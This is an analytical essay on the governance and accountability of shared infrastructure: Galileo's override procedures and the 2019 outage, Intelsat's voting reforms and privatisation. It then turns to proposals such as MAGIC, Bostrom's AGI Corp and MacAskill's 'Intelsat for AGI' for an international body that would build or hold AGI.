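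EU law defines Galileo as a civil system under civil control, but armed forces can use it too, including hostile ones. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, complained to NATO defence ministers that the planned signals would make it harder to deny navigation to an enemy while keeping it available to allied forces. The EU and the United States settled the dispute in 2004 by choosing signal designs that would let armies jam the civil signals without disturbing the military ones. European governments kept for themselves the decision about what Galileo should do in a war.

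### Who owns it and who runs it

*Regulation (EU) 2021/696* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2021) makes the EU the owner of the satellites, ground stations and almost everything else that it pays for in full. The 2021 to 2027 budget gives about €9 billion to Galileo and EGNOS, a smaller system that corrects navigation signals over Europe.

The Commission has overall responsibility, sets priorities and technical requirements, and supervises the other bodies. The EU Agency for the Space Programme, based in Prague, runs the service, largely through contractors. The European Space Agency (ESA) designs and develops the satellites and parts of the ground system, and buys them from industry. ESA is a separate international organisation with some members outside the EU, and EU law does not bind it. The Commission and the Prague agency therefore have a partnership agreement with ESA that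 obliges ESA to comply with the Commission's decisions on the programme.

Each member state has one vote on the Agency's Administrative Board, and the Commission has three. The European Parliament chooses one member, who cannot vote. The Commission proposes at least three candidates for Executive Director, and the Board appoints one by a two-thirds majority for a five-year term, which can be extended once. MEPs may question the chosen candidate but cannot reject them. The Board can also dismiss the director by a two-thirds majority.

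The director must not take instructions from any government, a rule similar to the ECB's. But the same regulation requires the director to ensure that the Agency can respond to orders from the Council of Ministers under a separate foreign policy decision. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on the European Union Space Services Agency* (April 2026) would rename the Agency and give it its own founding law.

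### How the Council gives orders

The separate decision is the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2021/698* (2021), which replaced similar rules from 2004 and 2014. CFSP stands for common foreign and security policy, an area where EU governments normally decide unanimously. Ministers adopted the decision by written procedure, without meeting, according to a notice sent to the Austrian Parliament.

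It covers two kinds of threat. The deployment, operation or use of the system may endanger the security of the EU or a member state, or seriously harm their essential interests. An enemy using Galileo to guide drones would be an example. The system itself may also be in danger, for instance from a cyberattack on a control centre. The procedure is the same in both cases:

1. Any member state, the Commission, the Agency or the centre that monitors Galileo's security must immediately tell the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, what it knows about the threat. She must immediately inform the Council.
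2. The High Representative proposes instructions, with an assessment of their impact. The Agency and the Commission advise her on the wider effects, and a committee of national ambassadors may give the Council its opinion.
3. The Council decides unanimously and instructs the Agency or the monitoring centre, which the Agency runs.
4. If the danger is too urgent to wait for the Council, the High Representative may issue provisional instructions herself, or have the most senior official of the EU's diplomatic service do so. She must inform the Council and the Commission immediately.
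5. The Council must confirm, change or revoke her instructions "as soon as possible". They expire after four weeks if it does nothing.

In the preamble, the Council expects that some decisions will have to be made within a few hours. The High Representative therefore prepares operational procedures, which may include ready-made instructions, and the ambassadors approve them. Officials rehearse the procedures every year. The decision does not list what the Council may order, but the options presumably include switching off or degrading the open signal while the encrypted one continues.

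When the High Representative has acted alone, the Council probably needs unanimity to revoke her instructions, because the decision gives no voting rule for revoking them and unanimity is the usual rule for foreign policy. In that case, one government could stop the other 26 from revoking the instructions, which would last for up to four weeks unless she withdrew them herself. One government could also prevent the Council from extending them. The decision does not expressly forbid her to issue new instructions when the first set expires.

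### A security board that the operator cannot overrule

The programme needs approval from the Security Accreditation Board before it can launch a satellite or operate a ground station. Each member state has a representative on the board, and the Commission and the High Representative each send a non-voting representative. If the members cannot reach consensus, they decide by qualified majority.

The board is legally part of the Agency, but the Executive Director has no authority over its decisions. The board drafts its own part of the Agency's work programme, which the Administrative Board must include unchanged. Its staff may not do any other work for the Agency, and its chair, not the Executive Director, recruits and disciplines them.

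This separation is useful because operators are under pressure to launch on time. A postponed launch costs money and annoys governments immediately, while a security weakness may stay hidden for years. A director in charge of both the schedule and security would be tempted to accept the weakness. Congress ended a similar conflict at the US Atomic Energy Commission by splitting the commission up, while the EU separated the two functions within a single agency.

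The board is separate from Galileo's operator but not from its owners, since the board's members represent the governments that pay for the system. Under the regulation, the board's timetable must also not hamper the programme's. The board judges the system's security, not its reliability, so its approval would not have protected users from a badly managed upgrade like the one in 2019.

The board also supervises a group of member-state representatives who manage the satellites' "flight keys", so the operator relies on cryptographic keys that governments hold jointly. This arrangement is related to the kill switches that some writers propose for AGI data centres.

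### The encrypted signal and the United Kingdom

Anyone can use Galileo's open signal free of charge. The public regulated service is a separate, strongly encrypted signal for government-authorised users, such as armed forces, police and emergency services. It should keep working when someone jams the open signal or broadcasts a false one.

A 2011 decision of the Parliament and the Council governs access to the service. Member states, the Council, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service have access by right, and each government chooses its own users. A country outside the EU needs one agreement with the EU on protecting classified information and another on access. Such a country may also join the Galileo programme and help pay for it, but the 2021 regulation forbids giving the country any power over decisions. Norway and Switzerland take part on those terms.

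The United Kingdom had helped write the 2011 rules. It had also contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo, by its own government's estimate, and British companies had built important parts of the satellites. In 2018 the Commission said that Brexit would end British companies' work on the secure parts of the system, and that British forces would need an agreement to use the encrypted signal. The British government wanted to stay involved in the design as well, arguing that it could not let its armed forces depend on a system whose security it could not check.

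Theresa May, the prime minister, gave up on the encrypted service at the end of November 2018. Her government planned a British system instead, which cost roughly £60 million before the next government cancelled it in September 2020. The United Kingdom lost its access when the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020, and it did not get its contribution back. British phones still receive the open signal.

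The EU had a reasonable case, because a country that is free to leave the common rules on secrecy should not automatically keep access to the secrets. But the dispute also shows that having contributed to a jointly owned system gives a state little once it loses its vote. The British government lost access to the part of Galileo that its armed forces most wanted, whereas a government that leaves CERN can still read everything the laboratory publishes.

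### The outage of July 2019

Galileo's satellites rely on control centres at Fucino in Italy and Oberpfaffenhofen near Munich to calculate where each satellite will be and how its clock will drift. The centres send these predictions to the satellites, which broadcast them. The predictions must be very accurate, because a clock error of one millionth of a second changes the measured distance to a satellite by 300 metres.

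On 10 July 2019 Galileo's ground system stopped producing usable predictions, although the satellites were healthy. The Commission explained that staff were upgrading the control centres at the time and that neither centre could take over from the other as it normally would (Gutierrez, *Brussels View*). The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2019) reported that the fault affected equipment at both sites.

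The Commission says the failure lasted from 10 to 17 July, while the European Parliament counts a six-day interruption. The Agency confirmed on 18 July that service was back. Four days later it sent users a formal notice that read, in full, "The service is restored" (Dovis, Minetto and Nardin, *Analysis of the Signal Outage*).

Many users did not notice the outage, because most receivers also use GPS or other systems. Receivers that relied only on Galileo could not calculate a position, although the search and rescue service kept working, according to AIN's *Europe's Galileo GNSS Malfunction Was 'Major Incident'* (2019). The programme may not have broken its published commitments. Galileo could be down for 6.9 days in any 30 and still meet its minimum performance levels, according to berthub.eu's *The July Galileo Outage*. Under the 2021 regulation, the service comes without warranty.

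Companies that had built products around Galileo complained most about the lack of information. One commentator told Gutierrez that the first notice came 14 hours after the failure and gave no cause or expected repair time. An industry executive said that the signals' health flags, which should warn receivers about bad data, showed no problem until the very end. According to Gutierrez, neither ESA nor the Agency could speak without clearance from the commissioner's personal staff. Galileo's civil operator was no more open than the military operator of GPS, the US Air Force, which published a full explanation the day after a GPS fault in January 2016.

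### What the inquiry found and what the public saw

The Commission set up a board of independent experts to investigate, and they submitted their conclusions on 4 November 2019. According to de Selding's *Galileo July outage caused by ‘mishandling & improper installation of equipment’*, the board blamed the mishandling of equipment that staff had installed temporarily for the upgrade, along with other faulty installation work. One of its ten recommendations was that the Commission should review how it, ESA and the Agency worked together and give the Agency more autonomy, Agence Europe reported in *Governance of European Galileo programme on radar of an independent Inquiry Board*, citing a document it had seen.

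The inquiry is more credible because its experts criticised the governance of the programme, including the role of the Commission, which had appointed them. Thierry Breton, who became the responsible commissioner that December, accepted part of the criticism. He acknowledged some "panic" and that people had not known exactly who was doing what, according to Hansens, in *Thierry Breton intends to put governance of Galileo programme back in order*. The 2021 regulation sets out each body's tasks in detail but leaves overall responsibility with the Commission.

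The public received only a summary of the inquiry. Spaceopal, which operates the service for the Agency, said in *July Galileo Service Incident Inquiry Board Results* (2019) that the detailed analysis of the causes and the full recommendations remained at the Commission's discretion. Protecting a control centre from possible attackers is a good reason to hide its weak points. But Gutierrez suggests that another motive was to avoid revealing which contractor was to blame, as a precise description of the fault would have done. That is a poor reason for secrecy about a public system, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the report was withheld because of it.

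In November, MEPs on the Parliament's industry committee questioned the Commission about the inquiry. Elżbieta Bieńkowska, Breton's predecessor, replied by letter that an action plan was nearly ready and that the Commission expected to present it to the member states in December (Agence Europe's *Bienkowska confirms imminent readiness of action plan to implement recommendations* (2019)).

### Auditors and the yearly vote on spending

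The Parliament and the Council approve Galileo's budget each year, so MEPs have real power over its money in advance. Afterwards the European Court of Auditors checks the accounts, and the Parliament votes on discharge, its formal approval of how the budget was spent. In its discharge resolution for 2019, published on EUR-Lex, the Parliament regretted the outage and welcomed the inquiry. According to the Parliament's summary, it also called on the Commission and the Agency to follow the inquiry's recommendations.

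Much of the money reaches the Agency through agreements with the Commission, outside its core budget. In 2019 the Agency paid out €523 million of this money for Galileo, EGNOS and related research. The Commission answers for these funds in its own discharge, where they are a tiny part of the EU's total spending, so an MEP who wants to penalise somebody for a failed upgrade has no obvious vote in which to do it.

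The Court of Auditors has also examined how well the EU managed Galileo, a broader review than the financial audits at CERN. In 2009 it reported that the Commission had prepared badly for a partnership with private companies that collapsed in 2007. It found that governments had intervened on behalf of their own industries and held up decisions, and that the public cost of the development phase had nearly doubled, from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion. In 2021 it concluded that Galileo's services were running but that the Commission had no comprehensive strategy for getting people to use them. The 2009 report shows that close control by governments can itself cause failures.

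Refusing discharge has little direct effect. The Council, which can take control of Galileo, will not answer MEPs' questions about its spending. The Parliament has repeatedly refused it discharge for this reason since the 2009 budget, and the Council has carried on as before.

### Who checks the ministers

The override gives elected governments control. A minister who votes for an instruction answers to a national parliament, and because the vote must be unanimous, the minister cannot claim that the others forced it through. But the parliament can hold the minister to account only if it knows about the vote, and the Council will probably keep any instruction secret while the danger lasts. The decision does not require anyone to publish anything afterwards.

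It also gives the European Parliament no role. MEPs may question the High Representative about foreign policy in general, and a few can see some classified Council documents. Parliament also has a little power over her position because she is a vice-president of the Commission. If it censured the Commission, she would have to give up her duties there, but she would remain High Representative, the post that allows her to instruct Galileo's operator.

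Courts are not much better placed to review ministers' orders. The EU treaties largely exclude foreign policy from the Court of Justice's jurisdiction. In September 2024, in a case about the EU's mission in Kosovo, the Court held that it can hear claims about foreign policy acts that are not directly related to political or strategic choices. A decision to switch off a signal during a war would almost certainly be such a choice. Someone injured because the Agency carried out the order carelessly might have a better chance, since the Agency must compensate people for damage its staff cause and the Court decides those disputes. The public can request the Agency's documents and appeal refusals to the Ombudsman or the Court, but EU law exempts documents whose release would harm security or defence.

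In Bovens's terms, the override provides a good deal of control but little accountability. The need for speed and secrecy justifies some of this during a crisis, when an enemy would learn from a public debate what to expect, but it does not justify permanent silence. Within a few weeks of each use, the Council could report it to a small group of MEPs with security clearance, without delaying any instruction.

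If the Council used its override to switch off Galileo's open signal, the disruption to civilians would be tolerable because most phones would continue with GPS, as they did during Galileo's outage in July 2019. The disruption would be far worse if the United States had degraded GPS in the same crisis, which is the situation Europe built Galileo for. Italy or Germany could also seize the control centre on its territory, although the other centre is designed to take over.

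## Intelsat: votes in proportion to investment

Intelsat, which owned the first global network of communications satellites, began by giving each member votes in proportion to its investment. By contrast, the largest contributor to CERN has one vote in 25, and every EU government has the same veto over an order to Galileo, however much it paid towards the satellites. Intelsat's rule gave the United States an outright majority, which it lost nine years later under new terms it had agreed to.

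### Why the United States shared the network

In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and the money to build a satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by a research group that proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", gives three reasons it did not. The government wanted a quick victory in the space race, and it wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, which would probably have served only the profitable routes between rich countries.

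In 1962 Congress provided for a new company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to set up a global system with foreign partners. Comsat described itself as privately owned (COMSAT 1978). Telephone and telegraph carriers held half its shares and the general public the other half, but the US president appointed three of its 15 directors.

American officials expected developing countries to demand one vote per state, so they kept the first negotiations outside the United Nations and limited them to western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia.

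### The interim terms of 1964

The negotiations produced two linked agreements, which the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) prints together. Governments signed the first, and each then either signed the second itself or chose a telecommunications body to sign it, such as Comsat for the United States and the federal post office for West Germany.

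Every signatory had a quota, based on forecasts of international telephone traffic. The quota fixed the signatory's share of the estimated $200 million cost, its share of the satellites and its votes on the committee that ran the system. The forecasts also counted long-distance domestic calls, for example to Hawaii, which increased the American share. The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75, Italy 2.2, and Japan and Switzerland 2 each. (Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 per cent, but the agreement's annex says 61.0.)

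If the committee could not agree unanimously, a simple majority of votes settled most questions, so the United States could win by itself. The others could have stopped it only by staying away, since a meeting needed members with at least 8.5 votes besides the American ones. Fourteen major matters, including budgets, large contracts, charges and the type of satellite, required more:

votes in favour ≥ largest member's vote + 12.5

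At the start, the required majority was 73.5 votes out of 100. The United States had 61 and the other members had 39 between them, so neither could reach that majority alone. The United States needed another 12.5 votes. Britain and France together had enough, but France and West Germany, with 12.2, did not.

The 15 European signatories had 30.5 votes. If they all refused to support a proposal, it failed, because the United States needed 12.5 votes beyond its own and could get only 8.5, from Canada, Australia and Japan. But for several decisions about building the first global system, the required margin dropped to 8.5 after 60 days, so Europe could delay those decisions but not prevent them.

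Existing members' quotas shrank to make room for new members. The combined quota of Canada, Australia and Japan immediately fell below 8.5, so the United States needed at least one supporter besides those three, which could be a new member. The agreement limited new members' original quotas to 17 per cent in total. The American share therefore could not fall below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 per cent, which preserved both its majority and its veto.

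Forethought notes that the committee made most decisions unanimously. This is weak evidence that the members had equal influence, because a member who knows it will lose a vote has little reason to insist on one.

### Comsat's two jobs

Comsat cast the American votes on the committee and managed the system. As manager, it drafted the budget, recommended which satellites to build, chose contractors, signed the contracts and operated the satellites.

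The committee had real powers over its manager, Comsat. It set general policy and had to approve any contract above $500,000. Its members could inspect the accounts, and each could demand the information they needed to do their job. But Comsat had more votes than all the other members combined. The agreement dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest by putting Comsat's management fee on the list of major matters, so Comsat could not set its own pay. It offered no way to replace Comsat as manager, because the treaty itself gave Comsat that role.

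The system produced results quickly. Comsat had ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, before the governments signed, and it went into orbit in April 1965. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

### Objections and renegotiation

European governments objected to the American majority and to having an American company run a system they partly owned. They also wanted more contracts. The agreement promised to spread work among members roughly in line with their quotas, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and speed, and American firms had far more experience. Some Europeans also wanted their own regional satellites. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* collects papers the US delegation prepared, including positions on procurement, the Europeans' common stance and benefits to developing countries.

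States with little traffic had the more basic complaint that a signatory with a quota below 1.5 per cent had no seat on the committee unless it formed a group with others. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 founded a rival, Intersputnik, which gave each member one vote but attracted few customers. Its founding agreement, as amended by Intersputnik (1996), stresses respect for the sovereignty and independence of states.

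Under the 1964 agreement, permanent arrangements were to follow. The committee had to report on them by the start of 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. The new terms had to protect existing investments, admit any member of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and give all members a say in general policy.

This promise was weaker than it looks. The agreement named 1 January 1970 as a target for the new terms, but the old ones would continue until replaced. The new terms also needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members, holding at least two-thirds of the quotas, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*. The United States could therefore have blocked them and kept its majority.

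The negotiations took three conferences between February 1969 and May 1971. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970 that became the basis of the final text, which took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late.

### The permanent terms

The new treaty, reproduced in DIPublico's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), divided power among three bodies. Governments met in the Assembly of Parties, normally every two years. The Assembly decided on amendments to the treaty and heard complaints from members, but could only make recommendations on general policy. The telecommunications bodies met every year in the Meeting of Signatories, which set general rules on charges and access. Each member had one vote in both the Assembly and the Meeting, and substantive decisions needed the support of two-thirds of those voting.

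The Board of Governors controlled the satellites, contracts and budget, and its votes still depended on investment. Each signatory's investment was now based on its actual use of the system. About 20 governors represented the largest investors or groups of investors. Up to five more could represent regional groups of at least five small signatories, however little they had invested.

No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and the Board shared out any excess equally among the other governors. If the Board could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors. The second option let the other governors overrule the three biggest investors.

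| | Committee, from 1964 | Board, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61 per cent at first, never below about 50.6 | At most 40 per cent |
| Could the United States pass a decision alone? | Yes, except on the 14 major matters | No |
| What did it need for a major decision? | 12.5 more votes, or in some cases 8.5 after 60 days | At 40 per cent, another 26.7 per cent and at least three other governors |
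| Could it block a decision alone? | Yes, always | At 40 per cent, yes, unless all but three governors voted in favour |

With three allies on the Board, the United States could still block any substantive decision. After a transition that lasted until 1979, Comsat also lost management of the system to a Director General, whom the Board appointed and the Assembly confirmed.

### Why the dominant member agreed

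The United States gave up its majority although the treaty would have let it refuse. Four conditions made this worthwhile:

1. It needed other countries' traffic and ground stations. An international call by satellite requires a station at each end, and every government decided what could operate on its own territory. The system also needed radio frequencies, which states allocated through the ITU with one vote each.
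2. Other members might eventually turn to rival systems. In 1964 the Europeans considered threatening to build one, but realised that they lacked the technology. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink.
3. The United States had already made the decisions it cared about most. It had secured geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and can serve developing countries through simpler ground stations than AT&T's design required.
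4. It could afford to lose some votes. Its armed forces had their own satellites for secret communications, the new treaty protected Comsat's investment, and 40 per cent of the votes was still enough to block most proposals.

One case cannot show which of these conditions was essential. The first probably mattered most, because even a country with no satellite industry could refuse to connect. The second was weaker than it might seem, because western Europe still depended on American rockets. When France and West Germany built their Symphonie satellites, the United States agreed to launch them only for experimental, non-commercial use. That restriction helped persuade European governments to develop the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979.

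The promise to renegotiate also helped, because it forced the United States to hold a conference and listen to a common European position. But a dominant member that needed nothing from its partners could have kept the same promise by negotiating without ever reaching an agreement.

### Who could hold Intelsat to account

Under the permanent terms, the Board could instruct the Director General and could dismiss him for cause without asking the Assembly. However, most governors worked for national post offices or telephone companies, so voters could influence the Board's decisions only indirectly. A British MP could question the minister responsible for the Post Office. Comsat's governor worked for a private company, although the US government could instruct the company on foreign policy.

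Intelsat's signatories supplied its capital and earned a return on it, and users paid for the service. No parliament voted on its budget. Signatories had a strong commercial reason to watch costs and received annual accounts and reports on future plans. The public had no comparable right to information.

Signatories could take legal disputes to arbitration under a separate treaty, which took effect in November 1966 according to the UK Parliament's *Agreement on Arbitration* (1965). They could not claim compensation from each other when a satellite failed. Outsiders had less recourse. A would-be competitor sued Comsat under American antitrust law, and in 1991 an appeals court held that Comsat was immune for what it did as the American signatory, but not for what it did as an ordinary telephone carrier.

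Any government could stop Intelsat's service on its own territory by closing the ground station. Nobody could seize satellites 36,000 kilometres up, but the staff who controlled them worked in Washington. The United States therefore kept physical leverage over the system even after the voting reform.

### Privatisation and the supervisor left behind

Intelsat had to charge all users the same rate for the same type of service. This favoured poor countries with little traffic, which would otherwise have paid more. In the 1980s and 1990s, regional satellites and fibre-optic cables forced prices down on the busy routes, and the rule obliged Intelsat to cut its prices everywhere. Rich countries lost interest in the arrangement, and the United States had much less reason to support it once the Cold War ended.

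By the late 1990s Comsat owned only about a fifth of Intelsat, but the United States had other ways to put pressure on it. In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to American customers unless it privatised. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites and contracts to a private company of the same name.

The treaty organisation survived as ITSO, which has 149 member states but no satellites of its own. It supervises the company's promises to maintain global coverage, to give all users access without discrimination and to serve "lifeline" customers, who depended heavily on the old system. The contract containing these promises, the Public Services Agreement, also requires the company to fund ITSO. Since 2013 ITSO's Director General has had to negotiate the amount with the company's chief executive.

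In 2019 Intelsat refused to pay, according to ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). It also stopped supplying all the information it had agreed to provide. ITSO began arbitration, but Intelsat's bankruptcy suspended the case, and ITSO survived on successive short-term settlements. For 2025, ITSO was "unable to assess" whether Intelsat had kept its promises. ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) called the organisation "hamstrung" without adequate funding and suggested writing a minimum level of funding into the contract.

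These are ITSO's own accounts of a dispute over its budget. But they describe the same central weakness, that a supervisor can do little if the company it supervises can withhold both money and data. The harm to users may have been small, because they can now buy capacity from other operators. The last lifeline contracts expired in 2019, according to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the FCC, the American telecommunications regulator.

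The FCC has more power over the company than ITSO does. Some of Intelsat's American satellite licences require it to remain a party to the Public Services Agreement. The United States and Britain also registered the old organisation's orbital positions and frequencies with the ITU, and they license the company to use them. A government in Africa that believes the company has broken its promises can complain to ITSO, but it must rely on the American or British government to threaten the company's licences.

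The Luxembourg company SES bought Intelsat in July 2025 and took over its obligations. The FCC approved the sale without setting a level of funding for ITSO, noting that the contract sends disputes to arbitration. SES has since agreed to fund ITSO through the 2028 financial year. A working group of member states has discussed how to enforce the contract and what to do if the company goes bankrupt again (ITSO's *AP-41 WG Meeting 3 Final Report* (2026)). In February 2026 ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones* (2026) set out possible changes for the next Assembly to consider, but SES would have to agree to them.

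## Proposals for an international body that builds or holds AGI

In 1946 the United States proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would have controlled nearly everything a country needs to make an atomic bomb. It was never created, but its designers faced many of the same problems as people who now want governments to build or hold AGI together. One recent plan for AGI takes its name and voting system from Intelsat. Other plans draw on CERN, a fighter aircraft programme or ordinary company law.

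### The Atomic Development Authority

Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, the US under-secretary of state, asked five consultants to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led the group, and Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the physics. Their work became the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which appeared that March.

The consultants rejected the obvious plan of letting countries run their own nuclear plants, forbidding them to make weapons, and sending inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so the inspectors would have had to judge what a government intended. They would also have needed to know as much as the engineers they were checking, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would want a career policing other people's work.

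The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority should control the uranium mines, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and do the weapons research. Countries could keep less dangerous work, such as small research reactors. Because only the Authority could have an enrichment plant, any plant in national hands would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to establish its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have theirs, and they would have time to react before it could build bombs.

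Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The consultants had relied on early warning and had said little about punishment. Baruch wanted swift and certain penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as the controls took effect.

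Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and he wanted to keep the veto. In March 1947 he told the Security Council that the Authority would have a majority whose goodwill the Soviet Union could not rely on, and that his country would not let such a body control its economy. He had reason to expect such a majority, because when the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted on its report in December 1946, ten members supported it and only Poland joined the Soviet Union in abstaining.

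Ownership made his objection stronger. A hostile majority in the Authority could have not only published damaging reports, as it could in a body of inspectors, but also decided where to put the plants and how much nuclear fuel the Soviet Union got.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and finds that researchers mostly treat this failure as a warning. Some conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that China would see an AI plan that locked in an American lead the same way. Others also blame secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. But the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949, and might have refused any plan that required it to stop. So the case does not prove that a fairer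 voting rule would have saved the Authority.

### A laboratory with a monopoly

"CERN for AI" refers to many different plans. Supporters usually mean a laboratory that governments jointly fund and supervise through a council. Two features of CERN would be hard to copy. CERN publishes its results, and for an AI laboratory that could mean releasing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which anyone with enough computing power could then run. CERN also has no monopoly, since any country may build its own collider.

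Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a laboratory with a worldwide legal monopoly on training AI models with more than a set amount of computing. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger jobs and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the figure at about 20 times that for GPT-4, which was already on the market in 2023. MAGIC would lower the limit as training became more efficient, so whoever set it would decide how much of the AI industry the monopoly covered.

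Security would be as strict as in a nuclear weapons programme. Scientists would work in separate compartments, face prison for disclosing secrets and agree not to do similar work after leaving. MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it even with scientists from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues promise all members a fair share of the benefits, such as new medicines, but they do not explain how members would vote, who would appoint the director or how much each state would pay. They present the plan as a vision and deliberately leave its political feasibility aside. The missing rules still matter because, with this much secrecy, a government could be paying for research that none of its officials is allowed to see.

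*Taking control* (2023) claims that MAGIC would allow the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, with "world leaders and AI experts" deciding which innovations were safe and beneficial. That would be control by governments and specialists. For the oversight to be democratic, at least one elected forum would need to be able to question them.

Other proposals are for a body that would forbid superintelligence without building anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition centred on the United States and China. The coalition's Executive Council would need consensus to take new action. Such a body would be a regulator with no powerful AI system of its own to misuse.

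### A partnership that Washington runs

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, AI companies and allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips, build a large computing cluster in the United States and train one leading model as a pilot project. If the pilot went well, they would build a bigger cluster every year or two. No law would ban rival projects, but chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it.

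He considers three ways of sharing decisions: unanimity, one vote for each state, and votes weighted partly by financial contributions, as in the International Monetary Fund. Any of them could produce deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he expects the US government to make the decisions itself after notifying or consulting the others. He compares this arrangement to the Joint Strike Fighter, an aircraft programme in which allies share the cost and the United States gets the best access.

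Allies could still object or leave. Belfield argues that this would force the United States to keep most of them more or less satisfied. The argument is convincing as long as the partnership needs something from them, such as the chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Because each new cluster needs new chips and money, allies could bargain again every year or two. But an ally that left after the partnership had built AGI might take nothing with it, because the cluster would be on American soil, guarded by American security agencies. The United Kingdom had a similar experience with Galileo's encrypted signal.

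Belfield ranks a joint project above a corporate or purely national one for legitimacy, partly because several democratic governments would take part. He also writes that AI may change society so profoundly that it requires democratic consent. The project would need strong scrutiny, and he suggests "Congressional and judicial oversight", which would come from American institutions. A Dutch member of parliament could question only a Dutch minister, even about decisions the Americans had made.

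### A company with shareholders around the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) doubts that governments could agree on an international organisation in time, or that such an organisation could compete with private laboratories. He would leave AGI to one or more companies and let people and governments worldwide buy shares. His main example is a single American company, AGI Corp. The US government would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Some of the company's data centres would be in other countries to make expropriation harder.

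Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to almost 1, when one person owns everything. An American project owned equally by 4.2 per cent of the world's people would have a coefficient of 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is between 0.90 and 0.92.

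This comparison assumes that ownership brings equal influence, but Bostrom's own example has three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 0.1 per cent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, every 1,000 shares would include one privileged share with 1,000 votes and 999 ordinary shares with 999 votes between them. The founders or governments that held the privileged shares could outvote all the other shareholders combined. Bostrom offers the three classes only as an illustration and would like votes, as well as ownership, to be widely spread. But the fairness of his plan depends much more on how the company allocates the powerful shares than on how many people can buy the ordinary ones.

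A foreign government could influence AGI Corp by voting its shares, regulating the company's products at home, putting diplomatic pressure on Washington or, as a last resort, seizing a data centre on its territory. If AGI Corp were a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose, shareholders could sue it for neglecting that purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed company must hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to bring such a case. Most governments could afford that, and so could a group of small investors.

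The plan also keeps the operator separate from its regulator, which the treaty-based plans do not clearly do. But the regulator would be a single government with a strong interest in the company's success. In his single-company version, Bostrom suggests governments could subsidise AGI Corp and restrict its competitors' access to chips.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, is more specific than any of these proposals and includes a plain-English draft of the treaty. MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI" and expects many of the details to be wrong.

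Nine states would found the organisation. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join later as an ordinary member. The nine founders have about 9 per cent of the world's population. MacAskill concedes that this is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most people, and defends it as perhaps the only arrangement the United States would accept.

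The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, and would own the resulting models. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states. In his summary, members agree to ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty is slightly looser and lets a member use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model if the organisation approves and can check that the model will not be able to automate much AI research.

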